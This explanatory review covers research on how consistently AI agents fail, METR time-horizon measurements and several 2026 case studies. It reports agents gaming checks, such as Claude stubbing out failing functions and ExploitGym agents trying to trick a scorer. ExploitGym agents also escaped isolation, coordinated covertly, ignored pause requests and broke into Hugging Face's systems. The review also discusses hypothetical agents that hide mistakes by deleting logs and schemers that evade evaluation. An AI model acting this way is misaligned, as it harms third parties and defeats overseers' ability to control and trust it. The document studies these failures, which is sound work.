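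Long reasoning could be a symptom of the hesitation that often precedes a loop, but the evidence is mixed. The researchers counted how often the word "Wait" appeared relative to the length of the reasoning. On MMLU, more frequent use was associated with higher error incoherence, which they suggest might reflect excessive self-checking. They found no clear relationship on GPQA.

### Whether larger models make more random errors

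The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models got larger, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell quickly on the easy questions and slowly on the hardest. As a result, error incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe that rise as noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3's error incoherence did not rise with size on its hardest questions.

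The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this emphasis is selective. In most comparisons, error incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group.

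Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets, since two of the three kinds of evidence about intelligence showed a clear increase in incoherence. But those two were his survey and an experiment with very small networks, while the language models gave mixed results. The data much better support his more cautious version of the conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent on a fixed task.

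Larger models' errors may still be more random in practice if people give them longer tasks, because reasoning length predicted the randomness of errors better than model size did. A company that switches to a better model and then assigns it week-long projects could see fewer errors on the old kind of task, but the errors on the new projects could be more random.

### A network trained to find the lowest point

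In the experiment with small networks, Hägele and colleagues tested whether a model learns its goal before it learns to pursue it reliably. They used a four-dimensional function shaped like a valley, much steeper in some directions than in others. They wrote a program that moved towards the lowest point in steps of a fixed length, and recorded 20,000 of its routes, each 4,096 steps long.

They then trained networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step from its current position. The networks wrote positions and steps as strings of digits, much as a language model writes words. In the test, each network started from 4,096 different positions and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

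In this experiment, bias is the distance between the average final position and the lowest point, and variance is the spread of the final positions. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

The temperature was zero, so a network would always take the same route from the same position. The variance apparently reflects differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts, which makes it a different quantity from the one measured in the language models. If the starting points are spread evenly around the lowest point, a network that never moved would have almost no bias and a large variance, so low bias is weak evidence that a network has learned the goal.

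The LessWrong post raises a different objection, that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they were steering toward some other point. The experiment may show how imitation improves with size, but it can't show whether a capable system would adopt a wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule, and that a vanishingly small share of such systems optimise a fixed goal. Critics answered that an equally small share write grammatical English, yet training reliably produces systems that do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, saying his point was that every such property takes work to produce. He thinks developers work hard to reduce errors overall but do little to affect whether the remaining errors are consistent or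 random.

### Averaging several attempts

Combining several attempts partly cancels out random errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias, measured with squared errors, stayed the same.

If a model has a bias squared of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error incoherence is 0.75. Averaging eight independent attempts reduces the variance to about 0.04 and the error incoherence to about 0.27. The total error falls from 0.4 to about 0.14, but more averaging cannot bring it below 0.1.

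Averaging several attempts works for exam questions because an attempt has no consequences until the software reports an answer. An agent can't do this with an email it has already sent to a customer. It could compare several drafts before sending one, but this would only help with steps it can try out before acting. The researchers expect other methods of correcting errors to have a similar effect, though they didn't test any.

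### Why the measure misses loops

Error incoherence compares only the results of separate attempts, so a model that gets stuck in the same loop every time scores 0. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can fail as consistently as it succeeds.

On SWE-bench, for example, the researchers limited each run to 250 messages and one hour. If an agent reached either limit, they treated the software as unchanged, so the tests for the reported problem still failed. An agent that loops until the limit in all 30 runs therefore has an error incoherence of 0 on those tests. If it loops in only some runs and fixes the problem in the rest, it scores 0.5 with 15 loops and 0.9 with three. The score rises as loops become less common, even though the agent's behavior in each loop is the same.

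In the experiment with small networks, getting stuck even lowered error incoherence. The smallest networks eventually lost the right path and stopped making progress, which reduced the variance in their final positions, and their error incoherence levelled off below that of the larger networks.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure that have different causes and remedies. An agent that loops in some runs, misreads the task in others and runs out of time in the rest would produce highly variable results. Its developers would have to read the logs to find out which problem to fix.

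### Rare failures that serve a goal

Critics also objected to the word "incoherence". In everyday use, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or undermines its own plans, and such an agent would probably be bad at taking power from people. A model can have high error incoherence without doing either.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it could still pursue a harmful goal. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the remaining run spends six hours hiding a mistake by deleting logs and editing reports. On a pass-or-fail measure, its error incoherence is 0.999, even though every action in the bad run serves one aim.

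Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be much better, because the wrong goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time. That would make it harder for many copies to work towards the same harmful end. But a company that ran this agent a million times would have about 1,000 such failures, and one could be enough if the damage were permanent. Sohl-Dickstein also assumes that the goal changes during a run, which the measure can't show because it compares only final results.

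The post also says the paper assumes away "deceptive schemers", models that behave well when observed while planning to do something else. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, saying that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. This is true of failures that appear in the data, but a schemer that answered every exam question correctly while being tested would show no bias or variance, so the measure would not detect its plans.

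One of the researchers accepted part of the criticism and suggested the narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency". He said this differs from whether a model's errors within a single attempt are related, which the team hadn't studied. The team revised both the paper and the blog post. In the abstract listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, Hägele and colleagues had written that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. In the revised abstract, they write that the models' failures become more incoherent, and they call the measure "error-incoherence".

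Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper. In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues call their results "a piece of evidence" that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals nobody trained it to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

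The revised post also warns about badly chosen goals that developers do train for. The paper divides bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. Better training can shrink the first gap and the variance without changing the second. For example, an agent rewarded for closing customer complaints would become more reliable at closing them without reading them. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

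### Later evidence on consistent and random failures

No one seems to have published a repeat of these measurements on the strongest models of 2026. Several studies from that year are relevant, but they measure consistency in other ways.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on questions they nearly always answer correctly. It used question templates with variable values, such as the quantities in a word problem, and tried every possible value. The failures were concentrated on a few values, and the paper describes them as systematic, with patterns that persist across repeated samples. These failures are like those of the model that always fails one test in 100.

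The result doesn't necessarily conflict with *The Hot Mess of AI*, which found that larger models' errors became less random on easy questions. The result shows that a very accurate model can have low error incoherence, and that running it again may not fix its remaining errors.

Some variation in agents' behavior is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, for 1,140 runs in total. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered. For example, one run might search for "flights to Paris in May" and another for "Paris flights, May". Consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success, but variation in the details was not significantly related to it. The runs also tended to diverge early, which fits poorly with a gradual build-up of small random errors, though the paper leaves longer tasks,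 such as programming, to future work.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tried to separate consistent failures from random ones on long tasks by measuring how closely agents followed a standard path and how much this varied over three runs. The standard deviation across runs was 0.086 for tasks the agent always completed, 0.099 for tasks it always failed, and 0.109 for tasks with mixed results. The paper interprets this as two types of failure, with the agent consistently taking the wrong path on some tasks and succeeding or failing by chance on others.

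The differences are small, and three runs are too few to sort tasks reliably. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail all three runs about half the time, so some tasks in the "always failed" group probably belong in the mixed group. With 30 runs, its chance of failing every run would be about 1 in 800.

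## What long tasks and incidents show about sustained pursuit of goals

A model that answers exam questions consistently can still fail to stay on task in a job that takes a skilled person several days. To test for this, researchers have to give agents longer jobs and count how many they finish. The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents.

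### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the organisation updates as it tests new models, describes the procedure:

1. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task.
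2. An agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and change the scores where necessary.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

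The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

These are some of METR's estimates on its current suite of tasks:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
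| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four estimates in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated 14 models in January. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the estimates for recent models by up to about a fifth, so the table slightly overstates the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 relative to those of the two newest models. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

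METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's 50% horizon well, it needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon falls at a length where METR has little or no data. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR first estimated at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours.

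### What a longer horizon shows

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would take four hours to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours.

The tasks require more than repeating something easy. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. An agent that forgot its failed attempts would keep repeating them.

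The growing length of the tasks that agents can complete is fairly direct evidence against the forecast that they will get stuck more as they become more capable. An agent that loops until it reaches its limit fails the task. If a model completes half of its attempts at 12-hour tasks, at most half ended in loops, and some of the failures will have had other causes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the improvement mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, and an agent also needs to adapt in this way to get out of a loop.

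METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, though, because they come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

METR's time horizon indicates how long a plan an agent could carry out if it had a harmful aim, at least in the kinds of work METR tests. It shows very little about what the agent wants. METR scores each run by the result of one assignment, which doesn't reveal why the agent finished it. METR also doesn't check whether an agent's choices in one task fit the same aims as its choices in another.

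### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed a simple pattern in METR's first results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

P = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks.

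This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. An agent that has worked for an hour without failing is as likely to get through the next hour as it was to get through the first. Forethought's version of the essay gives one possible reason, which is that a task is a series of steps and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. A constant failure rate is the same assumption as a fixed accuracy per step, applied to minutes instead of steps.

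The model also predicts the 80% horizon. Setting 0.5^(t/h) equal to 0.8 gives

t = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32h

If long runs wore agents down, because their mistakes piled up or each repetition made another more likely, the failure rate would rise over the course of a task. Ord has since given up the constant rate, but because of evidence that the rate falls. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits this finding to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second parameter, k:

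P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate stays constant during a task if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. Better models had lower failure rates throughout the task but similar values of k. For the people who did METR's tasks, k was about 0.37.

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different success rates on other tasks:

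| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Hamilton's analysis compares tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show when in a task an agent went wrong. Suppose an agent fails half of all tasks at a rate of 10% per hour and the other half, which are harder, at 50% per hour. It will complete 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks, where a constant rate would have predicted 49%. The failure rate seems to fall, from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, only because the tasks the agent hasn't failed by the end of the first hour are mostly the easier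 ones.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These figures show no sign that agents get worse as a long task goes on, but such a mix of easy and hard tasks could hide a moderate decline.

### The gap in Claude Opus 4.5's results

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, meaning that it was estimated to complete half of tasks that long. If its failure rate were constant throughout a task, it would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 93 minutes and 94% of 27-minute tasks. METR estimated that it would complete only 80% of 27-minute tasks.

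Hamilton's extra parameter, k, explains part of the gap. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon is 44 minutes. To get 27 minutes, k would have to be about 0.48, roughly halfway between the typical agent's value and the human value, so Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k. But Hamilton's estimate for the model was close to those for other agents, which left Ord "pretty puzzled".

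Noise may explain the rest. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the bottom of that range, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from METR's estimate of 27 minutes. That estimate also comes from a fitted curve. A few surprising successes on long tasks would flatten the curve, raising the 50% horizon and possibly leaving the 80% horizon unchanged.

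If the gap is real, Claude Opus 4.5 was much better at long tasks than its failures on short ones would suggest. Loops might have caused some of those failures, but so might misread instructions, careless mistakes or faulty tests. Success rates don't show why a run failed, so someone would have to read the logs of the failed short runs to find out.

The question matters most for jobs that require near-perfect reliability. For an agent with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes, while a k of 0.6 puts it at about 15 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

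### Eleven days of work on one program

Agents have also done long jobs outside benchmarks. In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that the translation would have taken a small team a year.

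Each workflow was a loop. Typically, one copy of Claude did a piece of work, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections before the workflow moved on to the next piece. At one stage, 64 copies worked through about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling. Later, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. By the end, the new version had passed Bun's existing tests on all six types of computer it supports.

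This repetition was useful because Sumner could see after every round whether fewer errors remained. The work is weaker evidence that one agent can pursue a goal for 11 days, because many copies could do much of it in parallel, such as translating 1,448 separate files. The plan that connected these pieces was in Sumner's head, two written guides and the test suite.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and having Claude change the workflows when something went wrong. Two minutes into the first full run, the copies began overwriting one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, he asked for code that compiled, and Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Otherwise, the number of errors might have kept falling while the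 program got further from working.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he had an interest in a good result. But Willison (2026) found evidence that the program is in use. His copy of Anthropic's Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than the latest public release, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code had switched to the Rust version. The evidence doesn't show how many bugs the translation introduced, or how the project would have gone without someone watching it.

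### How often people have to step in

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers' agents became more successful between January and July at tasks of several lengths. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

This is quite different from METR's result for the same length of task. METR's agents get no help, but they have complete instructions. A researcher at OpenAI may intervene because they left out something important, changed the plan after an early result, or know about a problem in another project. An intervention could therefore be anything from rescuing a stuck agent to asking for a different colour in a chart, and OpenAI doesn't say how many were of each kind.

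The figure also covers only successful tasks. If agents got stuck and nobody stepped in, their tasks probably failed and so aren't counted. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions, left out those with an uncertain outcome, and says it hasn't settled how best to measure such things. The figure therefore doesn't show how often agents get stuck in loops, but it suggests that agents which finish half a day's work in a real research organisation often do so with a person guiding them.

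### Two research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed most of that steering in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has received data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model calls, and additional money for computing. The original authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

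The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, though the researchers had to patch a bug in the harness. Neither run ended in a loop of errors the agents couldn't resolve, although 9 of 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about this before the experiments had expected that outcome.

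The agents got stuck in a less obvious way. The agent working on tables tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments, and decided to argue that no good method existed. It had 110 hours left and never changed direction again. It then put its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and every round ended in a "weak reject". The reviewers identified serious problems with the experiments, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims.

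These ten rounds come close to an unproductive loop, because the paper got no nearer to acceptance. The text changed each time, so a detector that looks for repeated actions would have missed them. A harness could count rejections and, after perhaps four in a row, start a new attempt with an empty context window. The agents could have done this themselves by giving the work to fresh copies without the failed approach in their context, but they rarely did.

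The reviews may not have been a good enough reason for the agent to start again. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have approved of a good one. If they reject everything, the agent could learn nothing from ten rejections. The researchers also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have encouraged the agent to present its failure as a finding.

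The agents also broke rules they had acknowledged early on about how long to explore, when to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before its deadline, shortly after another rejection. In this they were unlike Bostrom's paperclip agent, which never stops checking its work.

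Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and most of the same problems appeared. This time the agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. They didn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

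### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many found ways to communicate and to reach the internet, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many agents persisted for days, although nobody had asked them to do this.

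Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, although activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th.

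Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part in the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an internal OpenAI model that the investigators call "highly persistent".

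The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that stealing the answers was less important to them. Many agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way, which the designers of ExploitGym hadn't realised. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check their method.

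That belief was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers at once. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some carried on for days after finding the right answer, and none of this work improved their scores. The extra work was as useless for the assigned task as a loop would have been, but it was varied and skilful, and it harmed another company.

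The account of the agents' motives has some weaknesses. It relies on the agents' chains of thought, which may not reveal everything that influenced them. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

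### A stable goal or an impossible task

One explanation is that the agents had a task with poorly defined limits and a strong tendency to keep trying. OpenAI reports that before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the agents had wanted to attack other companies for its own sake, agents with solvable tasks should have been just as interested. OpenAI also says its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that the ones driving the incident used unusually large amounts of reasoning.

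Some of their behaviour fits this explanation less well. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected information and access that might help the group. Others took part in experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do either, unless it thought it could no longer pass. Some recruiters did look for agents that believed this or had little budget left.

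The agents may also have adopted goals from one another. OpenAI found that they didn't consistently distrust goals suggested by other agents. In one case, an agent paused because it recognised that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

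Aims that change this easily aren't what people usually mean by a stable goal. The agents also got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and sometimes came into open conflict. But the aim of tricking the scorer outlasted many of the agents, because the message board preserved it. The agent that started the board passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, which then gave assignments to hundreds more. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to that coordinator. A group can therefore sustain an aim even if each member would drop it in a different setting.

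The impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, since similar behaviour had appeared earlier. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, during training on other tasks. Attempts to find hidden files and test the limits of the system became more common over one training run, and the training rewarded some of them. The models seem to have learned a general habit of treating every restriction as an obstacle to a passing score. Such a habit would reappear on many tasks even if the models had no single ultimate goal.

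OpenAI could separate the effect of the habit from that of the task by running the same model again in a secure setting, giving some agents only solvable tasks and letting others report that a task is impossible. If the attacks stopped in both groups, the task was mostly the cause. If they continued, the model would have a more general problem. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test because they had no access to the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the agents would behave in other circumstances.

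Letting agents report that a task is impossible would probably help only if training rewarded those reports. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for passing and nothing otherwise, and is 90% sure that its task is impossible. An honest attempt earns at most 0.1 points on average, while a cheat that works 30% of the time earns 0.3. If a correct report of impossibility earned 0.2 points, reporting would earn 0.18 on average, which is more than the honest attempt but less than the cheat. Developers would therefore also have to block or penalize cheating. If they made the reward for giving up too large, more agents could quit early, like those Kirgis and colleagues studied, which abandoned promising ideas within hours despite having days left.
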